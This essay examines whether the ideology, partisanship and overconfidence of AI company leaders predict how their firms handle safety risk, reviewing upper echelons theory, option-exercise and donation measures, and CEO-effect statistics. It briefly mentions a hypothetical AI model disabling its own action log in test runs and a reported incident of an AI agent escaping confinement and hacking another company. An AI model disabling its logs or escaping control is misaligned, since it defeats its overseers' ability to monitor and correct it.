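# Do the Ideology and Temperament of AI Company Leaders Predict How Their Companies Handle Safety Risk?

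## The question and the ideas behind it

For more than four decades, management scholars have studied how far a company's conduct reflects the people who run it. They compare chief executives' politics, careers and personalities with company outcomes such as acquisitions, accidents, fines and misleading accounts. This research has a new use in artificial intelligence, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and largely decide for themselves how to handle the dangers.

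The practical question is how much knowing an AI company leader's beliefs and temperament improves a forecast of how the company will handle safety risk. A weak test is whether a forecast based only on those traits beats a blind guess. A stricter test is whether adding them improves a forecast that already accounts for the company's finances, its rivals and the laws that bind it.

Journalists tend to assume that knowing a leader's ideology and temperament adds a good deal. VandeHei (2026) argues in *How to think about the AI gods*, which condenses a book by the reporter Kevin Roose, that knowing what motivates the best-known AI leaders helps explain their business strategies and their quarrels. Perhaps it does, but a writer who already knows what a leader decided can always describe the leader in a way that fits the decision, while a forecaster has to commit to a prediction before the leader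 decides.

### The companies and their leaders

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) gave him that title on 1 December 2026. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Elon Musk runs SpaceX, the home of the Grok models. Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026) lists both among the chief executives the White House invited to a signing in May, along with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down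 From CEO Role* names Mustafa Suleyman as chief executive of Microsoft's separate AI division.

It is harder to say who leads Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis, a co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Predicting the laboratory's conduct from its leader's character therefore requires first choosing which of the three men to study, and the right choice may depend on whether the decision concerns a release date or a research programme.

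Nvidia designs many of the chips that these companies depend on. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, reported that Huang resigned in November and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, would step in while the board looked for a successor.

### What there is to predict

"Handling of danger" covers at least three outcomes, and ordinary industry has a well-known case of each.

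Safety culture is an organisation's shared sense of how much safety matters when it conflicts with speed or money. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for proof that its industrial processes were safe.

Risk disclosure is what a company tells regulators, investors, evaluators and the public about the dangers of its products. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down. As a result, pilots' manuals did not describe the software. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

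Internal dissent means employees' objections to their company's safety decisions, whether raised inside or outside the company. For example, the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued that cold weather could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

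These outcomes are not necessarily correlated, and records of them can mislead. A company that publishes every alarming test result will look more dangerous than a rival that publishes none, and a company where people feel free to object will have more objections on file. Any study that counts reports or complaints therefore has to distinguish having more problems from being more open about them.

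### From a leader's mind to a company's choice

Upper echelons theory is the usual explanation of how a leader could affect such outcomes. In *Upper Echelons*, Hambrick and Mason (1984) proposed that top managers' backgrounds "partially" predict a company's strategic choices and performance. Many theorists of the time had held that managers hardly matter, because organisations change slowly and their surroundings determine most of what they do.

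The argument starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have too little knowledge and mental capacity to work out the best choice in a complicated situation. They therefore take shortcuts, which depend on their values and experience. In *Upper Echelons Theory*, Bekos and Chari (2026) describe three steps that filter a situation before a manager makes a choice. A limited field of vision determines what the manager looks at, selective perception determines which parts of it the manager takes in, and interpretation determines what the manager thinks those parts mean. These steps have already shaped much of the choice by the time the manager makes it.

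Two chief executives might receive the same report that a new AI model switched off the log of its actions in three of 200 test runs on office tasks. One executive used to direct a hospital, and the other made a fortune from a photo-sharing app.

The hospital director has asked to see every failed safety test. The app founder reads a weekly page about launch dates and user growth, and hears about the report when somebody mentions it in a meeting. When they read it, she studies the three failures and he notices the 197 clean runs. She works out that at a million runs a day, the same rate would mean 15,000 episodes with no record. He thinks of a bug like the hundreds his engineers have patched after a launch. She delays the release, while he goes ahead and orders a patch. Neither has lied, and neither thinks they have been careless. The theory doesn't settle which of them is right, since a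 fault in the test script might have caused all three failures.

AI leaders' public reactions in July 2026, after an AI agent escaped confinement and hacked another AI company, offer a rough parallel. Altman called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", and OpenAI stopped training the model, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a petition by 1,224 AI workers for regulation to pace development, while Zuckerberg disagreed with it. These differences can't safely be attributed to temperament, because Altman was speaking about his own company's model and the companies have different businesses to protect.

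Hambrick (2016), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, counts dozens of studies that confirm the theory's basic logic. But most of the classic work relies on visible facts such as age, education and career, because executives rarely sit for psychological tests. It links those facts to what companies did and leaves out the mental steps in between. Hambrick wrote in 2007 that these steps "still remain largely a mystery", a remark that *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons* takes as its starting point. Bekos and Chari cite one exception, a 2006 study by Cho and Hambrick in which managers' attention accounted for part of the link between the make-up of a top team and its strategy.

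The characteristics of a whole management team generally predict a company's choices better than those of the chief executive alone, so studying only a famous founder may miss most of the useful information. Executives under heavy pressure also rely more on habit and disposition, because they lack the time to analyse. If that holds for leaders at AI companies who must decide about a release within days, their character should affect those decisions more.

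### Room to choose

A leader's character can matter only where the leader has room to act on it. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein named that room managerial discretion in 1987. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, define it as the latitude of action open to a decision maker in a given situation, and trace it to three sources:

- **The industry.** Fast growth, volatile demand and products that differ widely from one another give leaders more room. Regulation, a market with few firms, and powerful competitors, suppliers or customers give them less.
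- **The organisation.** Spare cash and talent widen the options. Age, size, settled routines, heavy past investment and insiders with a stake in the status quo narrow them.
- **The leader.** Some people see options where others in the same chair see none, and some have the standing to push a choice through.

Bekos and Chari report evidence that this condition matters. The traits of top teams influenced strategic change more in the computer industry than in natural gas, and the traits of chief executives influenced performance more in the United States than in Japan.

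By the conditions on this list, fast-growing demand and changing products give AI leaders more discretion, while close watching among a few rivals and the vast sums committed to data centres give them less. VandeHei's sketch of Hassabis as a scientist who has to move fast in a race he did not want can be read as describing a leader with little discretion. If that is accurate, his caution would have been a poor guide to Google's release dates even while he was chief executive.

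Discretion is hard to measure, which weakens the theory. Without an independent measure, a researcher can explain any result afterwards by claiming that discretion was high where leaders mattered and low where they did not. Wangrow and colleagues reviewed more than 500 articles and found that many used the term only as a convenient framing. Few had tried to validate the concept, and most of the research studied industries and neglected organisations and individuals. In 2017, Jon Aarum Andersen proposed that researchers drop the concept. A reply, *Reaffirming the importance of managerial discretion in corporate governance*, points to studies in which panels of academics, security analysts and fund managers rated how much discretion executives have in different industries or countries. These ratings don't rely on executives' own accounts, which exaggerate their influence. But they describe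 a whole industry or country, so they provide little information about the discretion available at one company in a particular week.

### Ideology, partisanship and overconfidence

"What the leader is like" covers several traits that could have quite different effects. Political ideology is the direction of a leader's political values, from liberal to conservative, which researchers usually infer from donations. Partisanship is how strongly the leader identifies with a political side, whichever side it is. A conservative who gives to candidates of both parties and one who would never give to a Democrat may share an ideology but differ sharply in partisanship. Overconfidence is a lasting tendency to overrate one's own judgment or prospects, or to underrate the chance of bad outcomes. It is part of temperament, a person's stable dispositions, which also include narcissism and appetite for risk,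 and it is found in people of every political persuasion.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose that delaying a product costs $50 million, that a failure would do $10 billion of harm, and that the true chance of failure is 1%. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the cost of waiting, so a leader who weighs all of it should wait. An overconfident leader puts the chance at 0.3%, calculates an expected harm of $30 million, and releases the product. Another leader accepts the 1% but believes courts and insurers should deal with harm to outsiders, and so counts only the $4 billion that would fall on the company. This leader calculates an expected harm of $40 million, which is still less than the cost of waiting, and also releases the product.

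The two releases look identical from outside. Better evidence about the risk might change the overconfident leader's mind, but the other leader already accepts the evidence and would respond to a change in who bears the consequences. Partisanship could also affect the decision, if a leader dismisses a warning because it comes from an official of the opposing party.

### Three routes from leader to outcome

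The most visible way a leader's ideology and temperament can affect how a company handles safety risk is through decisions the leader makes personally, such as whether to delay a release or what to tell a regulator. These decisions are the easiest to study because they can be dated and are sometimes recorded in a memo.

Leaders also choose whom to hire, promote and dismiss, including the people who read test reports that the leaders may not read themselves. Bekos and Chari describe a 2003 study by Peterson and colleagues in which the way the top team worked together entirely explained the link between a chief executive's personality and the company's performance. A leader's choices about staff take effect slowly and can shape the company after the leader has left the job. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind from day to day, but he helped build the organisation that Kavukcuoglu took over.

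The remaining route is through signals about what the company rewards. Staff notice who gets a bonus after a rushed launch and what happens to the engineer who asked for another week. VandeHei reports that Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Newcomers can learn from such a gift what their boss worries about, even though no company decision depends on it. Signals probably matter most for safety culture and internal dissent, because an employee who expects punishment may never raise an objection, which leaves no decision for researchers to find.

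### When a link is not a cause

Nearly all the evidence on leaders comes from correlations, in which a trait and an outcome vary together across many companies. If a researcher finds more serious accidents at companies with conservative chief executives, the leaders' politics may have contributed, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

One is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the trait and the outcome. Drilling for oil is more dangerous than writing software. If oil companies also tend to appoint conservatives, conservative leadership will correlate with worse safety even if chief executives have no effect on it. Researchers can control for this by comparing oil companies only with other oil companies. Personality is harder to control for. *CEO personality and ideological corporate political activity* (Greiner, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting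 that personality underlies political ideology. In its sample of 329 large US companies, several personality traits correlated with how ideologically the company spent its political money. A careful disposition might therefore shape both a leader's politics and the leader's attention to safety, and researchers could mistake its effect on safety for an effect of politics.

A correlation can sometimes help a forecaster even if a confounder explains it. For example, an insurer who knows only a chief executive's politics could predict a company's risk a little better than chance if those politics were correlated with industry. But AI companies are all in the same industry, so a correlation that came from differences between industries, such as oil and software, would not help tell them apart. A board that wanted to make its company safer by replacing the leader would also need evidence that the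 leader's trait itself affects safety.

Reverse causation occurs when the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. For example, if politicians call for new rules after a bad accident, the chief executive might start donating to conservative candidates who oppose those rules. A researcher who later reads the donation records might wrongly conclude that the leader's conservatism contributed to the accident. Using only donations made before the accident removes much of the problem.

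The same confusion can arise when a company changes leaders. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that when Hassabis stepped aside, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule and several leading researchers had left for competitors. Someone studying Google later might blame its new leaders for a delay that began before they took over and may have contributed to their appointment. Huang's exit from Nvidia followed a two-week personal scandal rather than a run of late products. Departures like his allow a somewhat cleaner comparison of a company before and after, once the successor has been in the job long enough to have a record.

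## How ideology and overconfidence are measured

Researchers infer chief executives' traits mainly from public records. Most studies look at what executives do with their own company's share options and which politicians they donate to. Fewer studies use executives' words and how the press and their companies' annual reports present them.

### Holding options too long

A share option is the right to buy a company's share at a fixed exercise price, usually the market price on the day the company granted the option. If the exercise price is $28 and the share later trades at $50, the holder can buy the share and sell it for a $22 profit. Executives can typically use their options after about four years, and the options typically expire after ten.

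Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, reasoned that a chief executive who keeps declining to exercise stock options, even when the profit is large, probably has too much faith in the company's prospects. An ordinary investor usually does best to wait, because an option keeps some value until it expires and the investor can spread the risk by owning other things. A chief executive cannot sell the options or legally bet against the company's shares, and already depends on the company for salary, reputation and much of their savings. A cautious executive therefore exercises the options once the profit is large enough and invests the money elsewhere.

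To decide what counts as large enough, they assumed a risk-averse executive with two-thirds of their wealth in company stock. Under a standard model, this executive should exercise an option with five years left once the share price is 67% above the exercise price, and an option entering its last year once the share price is 40% above. Their results held up when they varied these thresholds.

Many later studies use the 67% cut-off, partly because it needs less detailed records. They often lack the terms of each grant, so they average across all the options that an executive could exercise and has not. Rayfield and Unsal, in *Do overconfident CEOs stay out of trouble?*, in effect calculate:

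(share price − average exercise price) ÷ average exercise price

With a share price of $50 and an average exercise price of $28, the result is 22 ÷ 28, or 79%, which is over the cut-off. Rayfield and Unsal class a leader as overconfident if this happens at least twice. Malmendier and Tate's earlier work also required a repeat, because a single late exercise might reflect a tip, a tax bill or a mistake.

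The formula varies between studies. *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2018) keeps the 67% cut-off but divides by the share price instead, so the same case gives 22 ÷ 50, or 44%. The share price would have to reach about $47 to meet the cut-off under the first formula and about $85 under the second. Two studies can therefore use the same name for the measure but classify different people as overconfident.

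### Other reasons to wait

Executives may also exercise their stock options late for reasons other than overconfidence. They might know good news that the market does not, want to postpone tax, hope to signal confidence to investors, or feel that cashing in would be disloyal. Malmendier and Tate tested most of these explanations by checking whether waiting paid off and whether each one also fitted these executives' acquisitions of other companies.

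Executives who exercised their options late do not seem to have been acting on inside knowledge, because on average they did not profit from waiting. They would have done at least as well by exercising a year earlier and buying a fund that tracked the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors do not seem to have taken late exercise as a signal of quality either. When late exercisers announced an acquisition, their company's shares fell by an average of 0.9% over three days, against about 0.1% for other chief executives. Neither postponing tax nor inertia explains why these executives bought other companies, and more than two-thirds of them had made other trades in their personal portfolios shortly before. A taste for risk does not explain why they tended to pay for acquisitions with cash rather than shares.

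Board pressure was harder to rule out, and Malmendier and Tate concede that they had no direct evidence on some forms of it. They did not test loyalty, but it also gives no obvious reason to acquire other companies, so the acquisition record is indirect evidence against it.

Much of this reasoning is specific to acquisitions, so researchers can't simply apply it to safety. Suppose a chief executive holds on to her options because she knows the company's plants are in excellent repair. When the plants then have few accidents, a researcher attributes this to her overconfidence instead of good maintenance. A disaster can also lower the share price and keep a leader's options below the cut-off, so the leaders labelled overconfident tend to be those whose companies have avoided one. Malmendier and Tate guarded against this in their 67% test by comparing only executives whose options had already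 passed the cut-off. Rayfield and Unsal score every leader without that label as not overconfident, including those who never had a profitable option to hold.

Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the overconfidence label against personality ratings. A consulting firm had interviewed thousands of candidates for management jobs, each for about four hours, and 67 of them later ran public companies. The nine who held options into the final year had lower ratings for listening and openness to criticism, as psychologists would expect of overconfident people. They also had lower ratings for general ability, so the measure may partly pick out weaker managers. The group of nine is small, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself.

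Executives who changed jobs provide stronger evidence against the measure. If it captures a lasting trait, an executive's label should stay the same at a new company. In *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek found 35 chief executives with at least three years of data at each of two companies, and 57% of them were labelled overconfident at one but not the other. Labels assigned by coin toss would change half the time. In a larger group of 635 senior executives, 258 (41%) changed label. Executives tended to keep their options at companies with strong cash flow and good prospects and to exercise them at weaker ones, as any sensible investor might. Confidence may vary with circumstances, but then it is a poor guide to what a leader will do at a new company.

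### Reading politics from donations

American political committees must report the names of people who give them more than $200. From these records researchers calculate a score:

(Republican donations − Democratic donations) ÷ total donations to the two parties

The ideology scale runs from −1, for someone who donates only to Democrats, to +1, for someone who donates only to Republicans. Chan describes a study of financial misconduct that scored company directors on the same scale.

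A leader who gives $60,000 to Republicans and $20,000 to Democrats has an ideology score of +0.5, which is the $40,000 difference divided by the $80,000 total. A leader who gives $20,000 to Republicans and $60,000 to Democrats scores −0.5. The two have the same partisanship score, 0.5, because partisanship ignores the sign. A leader who gives $40,000 to each party scores zero on both measures. A researcher studying ideology would compare the first leader with the second, while one studying partisanship would compare both of them with the third.

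The score ignores how much a person gives, so a single $250 cheque to one party produces the same extreme score as a lifetime of large donations. The direction and strength of partisanship also overlap in practice. *The Politics of CEOs* (Cohen, Hazan and colleagues, 2019) counted a chief executive as a supporter of a party that received at least two-thirds of their donations, which equals a score of 0.33 or more in either direction. By that standard, 57% were Republicans and 19% were Democrats. Strong partisans in such a sample are mostly Republicans, so a study that measures only direction may be picking up the effects of strength.

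Cohen and colleagues linked political donations to 89% of chief executives in the S&P 500, 82% at mid-sized listed companies and 72% at smaller ones. They required the same surname, a matching first name or nickname, and the same employer. If the employer was missing, they required a matching middle name or initial and a home within 50 miles of headquarters in place of the employer match. They treated executives without a match as missing data rather than as politically neutral, since some had given nothing and others had probably donated but not been matched.

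Executives also give to please a friend or to win access to whoever holds power. In 70% of Cohen and colleagues' observations, the executive had given to both parties. They argue that the overall pattern still reveals a preference even if individual gifts do not, which seems reasonable. Their method uses donations made up to three years after the year in question as well as four years before it. A study of accidents that did the same would be open to reverse causation, since an accident could affect later donations. Using only earlier donations avoids this. Party preference also varies by industry, with 89% of energy chief executives favouring Republicans, compared with 49% in business equipment, which includes computing.

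### Words, photographs and forecasts

Narcissism combines an inflated view of oneself with a need for other people's admiration, so it should show in public. In *It's All about Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) built an index of narcissism for 111 chief executives of computer companies. It combined five signs: how prominent the leader's photograph was in the annual report, how often the leader appeared in press releases, how often the leader said "I" and "me" relative to "we" and "us" in interviews, and the leader's cash pay and non-cash pay, each relative to that of the next-best-paid executive. Other researchers count self-referring words in letters to shareholders or on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Speechwriters and designers can affect several of these signs.

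Press-based measures of overconfidence rely on outsiders' impressions. Malmendier and Tate compared the number of articles that described an executive as "confident" or "optimistic" with the number that used words such as "cautious", "frugal" or "steady". Each of the main words was used to describe an executive less than once, on average, in ten years of coverage. In 55% of the "confident" articles, the executives had expressed the confidence themselves, so the measure partly reflects how leaders talk.

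Another approach compares what leaders predict with what happens. Kaplan and colleagues classified a company's earnings forecast as optimistic if it exceeded actual earnings. Leaders of companies with optimistic forecasts had personality profiles much like those of the late exercisers.

The measures agree poorly with one another. In *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?*, Hill, Kern and White (2014) calculated seven of them for chief executives of 94 large American companies. Only six of the 21 possible pairs had a statistically significant correlation. Self-referring language, relative pay and purchases of company stock correlated with none of the other measures. The value of unexercised options correlated with favourable press coverage, at 0.51, but it correlated most strongly with the company's recent stock-market return, at 0.55. One would expect this if rising share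 prices were driving both option values and press coverage. Hill and colleagues then asked fellow academics to sort descriptions of the seven measures, and none qualified as an adequate measure of overconfidence.

Even among Malmendier and Tate's own measures, the two option tests correlated at 0.47 with each other but at only 0.1 and 0.05 with the press measure. They reply that noisy measures of a hidden trait always correlate weakly, and that all of theirs predict acquisitions. This is a fair defence of using the measures to estimate averages over hundreds of companies, but it gives little reason to trust them to tell whether one particular person is overconfident.

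### Scoring the AI leaders

The option measure works for almost none of these leaders. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon pay their chief executives mainly in stock awards, which arrive on a schedule and don't need to be exercised. Zuckerberg used the last of his early Facebook options in 2013. His wealth is now mostly in founder shares with ten votes each, and selling them would cost him control of Meta, so he has a reason to keep them besides expecting the price to rise. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which would leave him nothing to hold too long. Amodei owns part of Anthropic, but the measure assumes that a leader wants to protect a personal fortune, and he wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

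Musk comes closest to the textbook case, though at Tesla rather than an AI company. Tesla granted him ten-year options in 2012, and he began exercising the bulk of them only in November 2021, when the exercise price was $6.24 and the shares traded above $1,000. Because he held them into their final year, he would count as overconfident. But he was right to wait, so his delay, like that of some other late exercisers, might reflect good information rather than overconfidence.

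Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have traded publicly for years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX grew mostly as private companies, whose shareholders often can't sell when they like. A stock-market listing doesn't solve this problem quickly, because newly listed companies usually bar insiders from selling for some months. Malmendier and Tate's sample avoided these restrictions because it left out new listings.

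Donation scores are easier to calculate but harder to interpret. Hassabis, a British citizen who lives in London, cannot legally donate in American elections. Musk had given smaller sums to both parties, but the more than $250 million he gave to help Republicans in 2024 puts his score close to +1. Yet in August 2024, weeks after endorsing Donald Trump, he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it.

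Leading the Future, a political committee launched in 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation of AI. Cohen and colleagues divide a gift to such a committee between the parties according to how the committee splits its spending. A donor with very firm views on AI could therefore score near zero on their measure.

These leaders give long interviews, publish essays and testify under oath, so there is plenty of text to study. But private companies don't have to publish annual reports or hold earnings calls, so researchers would have to compare different kinds of speech. On Chatterjee and Hambrick's cash-pay ratio, Zuckerberg would look exceptionally modest because his salary is $1 a year. A count of "optimistic" and "cautious" words would be hard to interpret for Amodei, who often predicts enormous benefits from AI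 and warns of catastrophe in the same essay.

Comparing forecasts with results may be the most useful of these methods, because it doesn't require the leader to hold stock options or the company to be publicly traded. In April 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. This is evidence that he was overconfident about a delivery date, not that he underrates danger, and he has warned publicly about AI since 2014.

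## How much of a company's conduct depends on its chief executive

How much leaders influence their companies sets a rough limit on how well their traits can predict conduct within an industry, however accurately those traits are measured. If differences between chief executives produce 15% of the differences in companies' conduct, then ideology, overconfidence and all other traits together can account for only about 15%.

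### Managers who change companies

When a cautious person runs a cautious company, an outsider can't tell whether the caution comes from the person or the company. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, addressed this problem by following managers who moved between companies. If a manager makes many acquisitions at one company and then many at a second, where the previous management made few, the manager probably brought the habit.

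They used records of large American companies from 1969 to 1999 and kept managers who had spent at least three years at each of two companies. This left about 600 companies and slightly over 500 managers, of whom 117 had gone from one chief executive's job to another. The rest included finance chiefs and heads of divisions. For each outcome, such as debt or research spending, Bertrand and Schoar in effect fitted:

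outcome = company's usual level + effect of the year + company's current finances + manager's effect + unexplained remainder

The manager's effect is how far the outcome is above or below expectation wherever that manager works. Adding these effects raised the adjusted R² by more than four percentage points on average. (R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, and adjusted R² includes a penalty for each added term.) The gain varied widely between outcomes. For the number of acquisitions, adjusted R² rose from 25% to 28% with chief executives included and to 36% with the other managers as well. Including chief executives did not raise it for debt.

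Some of the effects were large. A manager at the 75th percentile added about three percentage points to a company's return on assets, which averaged 16%, and one at the 25th percentile subtracted about as much. Managers' habits also seemed to persist. If a manager's first company held one percentage point more cash than expected, the second held about 0.74 points more. When Bertrand and Schoar repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second company three years early, the figure fell to 0.05, which suggests that the change came with the manager. But they did not claim to have measured managers' causal effect, because companies don't choose their executives at random.

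### Changes the company did not choose

If a board that has decided to cut costs hires a known cost-cutter, the fall in costs may look like the new leader's effect. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to rule out the influence of the board's plans by studying departures that nobody at the company had planned. An early version covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007, according to their summary, which Small (2011) posted in *Managers Who Lack Style*. They found no significant abnormal change in a company's growth, investment, debt or profitability when its chief executive left because of death, ill health or, in some tests, ordinary retirement.

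Policies did change by abnormally large amounts after other departures, especially where the company probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this to mean that leaders can change a company, but in ways the board expected when it appointed them. They also found that leaders' styles did not carry over from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

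This result is evidence against the idea that a company's policies shift with its leader's quirks, but it does not show that leaders are interchangeable. Although death removes a chief executive more or less at random, the board still picks the successor, and a board that liked the old policies will look for someone to continue them. If one cautious leader succeeded another, the policies would not change, even if the leaders' caution mattered a great deal. The outcomes studied were also financial, and a leader might have more influence over maintenance or the treatment of complaints than over debt.

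A forecaster can treat the appointment of a cost-cutter as a sign that costs will fall, whether the cost-cutting was the board's idea or the new chief executive's. But replacing a leader may not make a company safer if the same board chooses the successor.

A second challenge is statistical. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and found generally weaker effects. They then assigned each manager's time in office to a randomly chosen company. The scrambled data gave results about as strong as the real data, even though managers could not have influenced companies they never worked for.

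Scrambling is an imperfect test too. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, simulated 10,000 datasets in which individuals did influence their companies. After scrambling, the individuals still appeared to matter in 8,774 of them, so a researcher relying on that result could wrongly dismiss a real effect. In simulations where companies differed permanently but individuals had no influence, the standard method still detected individual influence about a quarter of the time, mostly when few people had changed companies. Studies of movers therefore make it plausible that managers differ in style, but their estimates of how much are not very reliable.

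### The CEO effect and luck

Other researchers estimate how much of the variation in companies' performance each factor explains, without focusing on managers who change companies. Quigley et al. (2021) define the CEO effect as the amount of variance in performance that differences between chief executives explain, after accounting for context. In one American sample that Quigley and Hambrick (2015) describe, calendar year accounted for 4% of the variation in return on assets, industry for 12%, company for 19% and chief executive for 13%. The remaining 52% was unexplained. Earlier estimates of the CEO effect were most often near 15%, according to Quigley and Graffin (2017).

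These figures have a flaw that a little arithmetic exposes. Suppose that leaders have no influence at all, that all companies are alike, and that each year's result is a fresh draw of luck. Let the results have a variance of 100 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and let every chief executive serve five years. Good and bad years partly cancel out within a tenure, but not completely. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws:

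variance of five-year averages = 100 ÷ 5 = 20

apparent CEO effect = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

Some leaders in this imaginary world have five lucky years and others have five unlucky ones, and a simple analysis counts that luck as their effect. With two-year tenures this false effect would be 50%, and with ten-year tenures 10%. A researcher who first removes each company's average will shift part of the false effect to the company. For example, if every company has two leaders in ten years, 10% goes to the company and 10% to the chief executives.

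Fitza (2014) made this objection in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, using simulated companies whose results depended only on chance. According to Carow, chief executives appeared to explain about 18% of the variation in the real data and about 13% in the simulated data. In line with these figures, Carrier Management (2015) reported that over 70% of the CEO effect in past studies could be due to chance.

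Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza's method was too crude. They used a multilevel model, which estimates how much leaders' averages differ beyond what yearly noise would produce. Luck alone would account for the variance of 20 in the example above, so the model would estimate the CEO effect at about zero. Carow reports that with this method the part due to chance fell from 13% to 0.1%.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that the problem returns under more realistic assumptions about chance. Luck can last, which is one reason to take this seriously. A lucky patent or a lost lawsuit may affect profits for years. If the correlation between one year's luck and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each additional year apart, the variance of five-year averages rises from 20 to 44.5, and leaders with no influence appear to explain 44.5% of the variation. A model that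 allows only for independent yearly noise will remove only part of this apparent effect, and the rest will be counted as the leaders' influence.

Quigley and Graffin seem right that estimates can be corrected for short-lived luck, and Fitza seems right that lasting luck is harder to separate from leadership. Estimates also depend on the method. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) generally confirmed that one alternative method gives a much larger CEO effect than the traditional ones. The familiar 15% figure for profits is therefore convenient but uncertain.

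### Chief executives and penalties

Profits are a poor measure of safety, so the closest evidence on a leader's influence comes from research on law-breaking. Kutter's 2022 dissertation at the University of Potsdam, *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, used enforcement records from more than 50 US federal agencies for 2000 to 2018. It defined misconduct as an offence that led to a penalty of at least $5,000. Of the 2,305 listed companies covered, 772 had committed a total of 28,590 offences and paid $57.3 billion in penalties.

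To separate the effects of chief executives from those of their companies, Kutter studied 272 companies connected by chief executives who had moved between them. These companies had 626 chief executives, 149 of whom had moved. Comparing companies that shared a chief executive also allows estimates of the effects of those who stayed at one company.

Chief executives accounted for 57% of the explained variation in whether a company committed an offence in a given year, 56% in the number of offences and 65% in the size of the penalties. The model explained 65%, 81% and 64% of the total variation in these three outcomes, so chief executives accounted for about 37%, 45% and 41% of the total.

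Kutter also estimated the model separately for each kind of offence. The table shows the results for whether a company committed at least one offence in a year. The first two columns of figures describe the whole model. The last column is for a test of the chief executives alone, in which independent noise would give a value of about 1.

| Type of offence | Variation explained | After adjustment for number of terms | Test of chief executives |
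|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 33% | 9% | 1.6 |
| Fair employment | 43% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Workplace safety | 61% | 48% | 3.3 |
| Environmental | 64% | 51% | 4.1 |

Chief executives seem to matter more for safety and environmental offences than for financial ones. When Kutter narrowed the financial category to accounting fraud and other securities offences, the CEO effect was no longer significant. One possible explanation is that American chief executives must personally certify their company's accounts, but no comparable federal rule makes them vouch for its safety, so they may have more room to neglect it. Another is that financial offences made up only 2% of the wider sample, compared with 69% for workplace safety offences, and a CEO effect is harder to detect when offences are rare.

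### Does luck explain the penalties too?

Kutter's sample has 3,137 company-years and 626 chief executives, an average of about five years each, so the 20% calculation applies almost unchanged. If the variation were only random yearly noise, chief executives would still appear to account for roughly 20% of it. Kutter's figures imply 37% to 45%, so short-lived luck could account for at most about half of the measured effect.

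The same check works for each kind of offence. Judging by the size of Kutter's adjustments, the model has about 800 terms to fit 3,137 observations, so it would explain around 26% of the variation even if the data were pure noise. The 33% it explains for financial offences is not far above that, but the 61% for workplace safety and the 64% for environmental offences are well above it.

Luck that lasts for years is a more serious objection. A dangerous plant can produce violations every year until it closes, and an agency can inspect one industry more closely for several years. Railway safety violations alone made up more than a quarter of the offences in the wider sample. Kutter controls for permanent differences between companies, for events that affect all companies in a given year, and for finances such as size and debt. These controls would miss a hazardous factory that a company bought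 in 2006 and sold in 2011, and whoever ran the company in those years would look careless. In the earlier example, luck that faded by half each year produced a false effect of 44.5%, about as large as any of Kutter's.

The small share of chief executives who had changed companies, about 24% in Kutter's sample, adds to the doubt. In Carow's simulations where 25% of people changed companies and individuals had no influence, the standard method still detected influence in about a third of cases. Most of those simulations had several people at each company, so the error rate may differ for chief executives, who serve one at a time.

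It is therefore reasonable to believe that chief executives affect safety and environmental offences, and to treat 37% to 45% as a generous upper limit on their effect.

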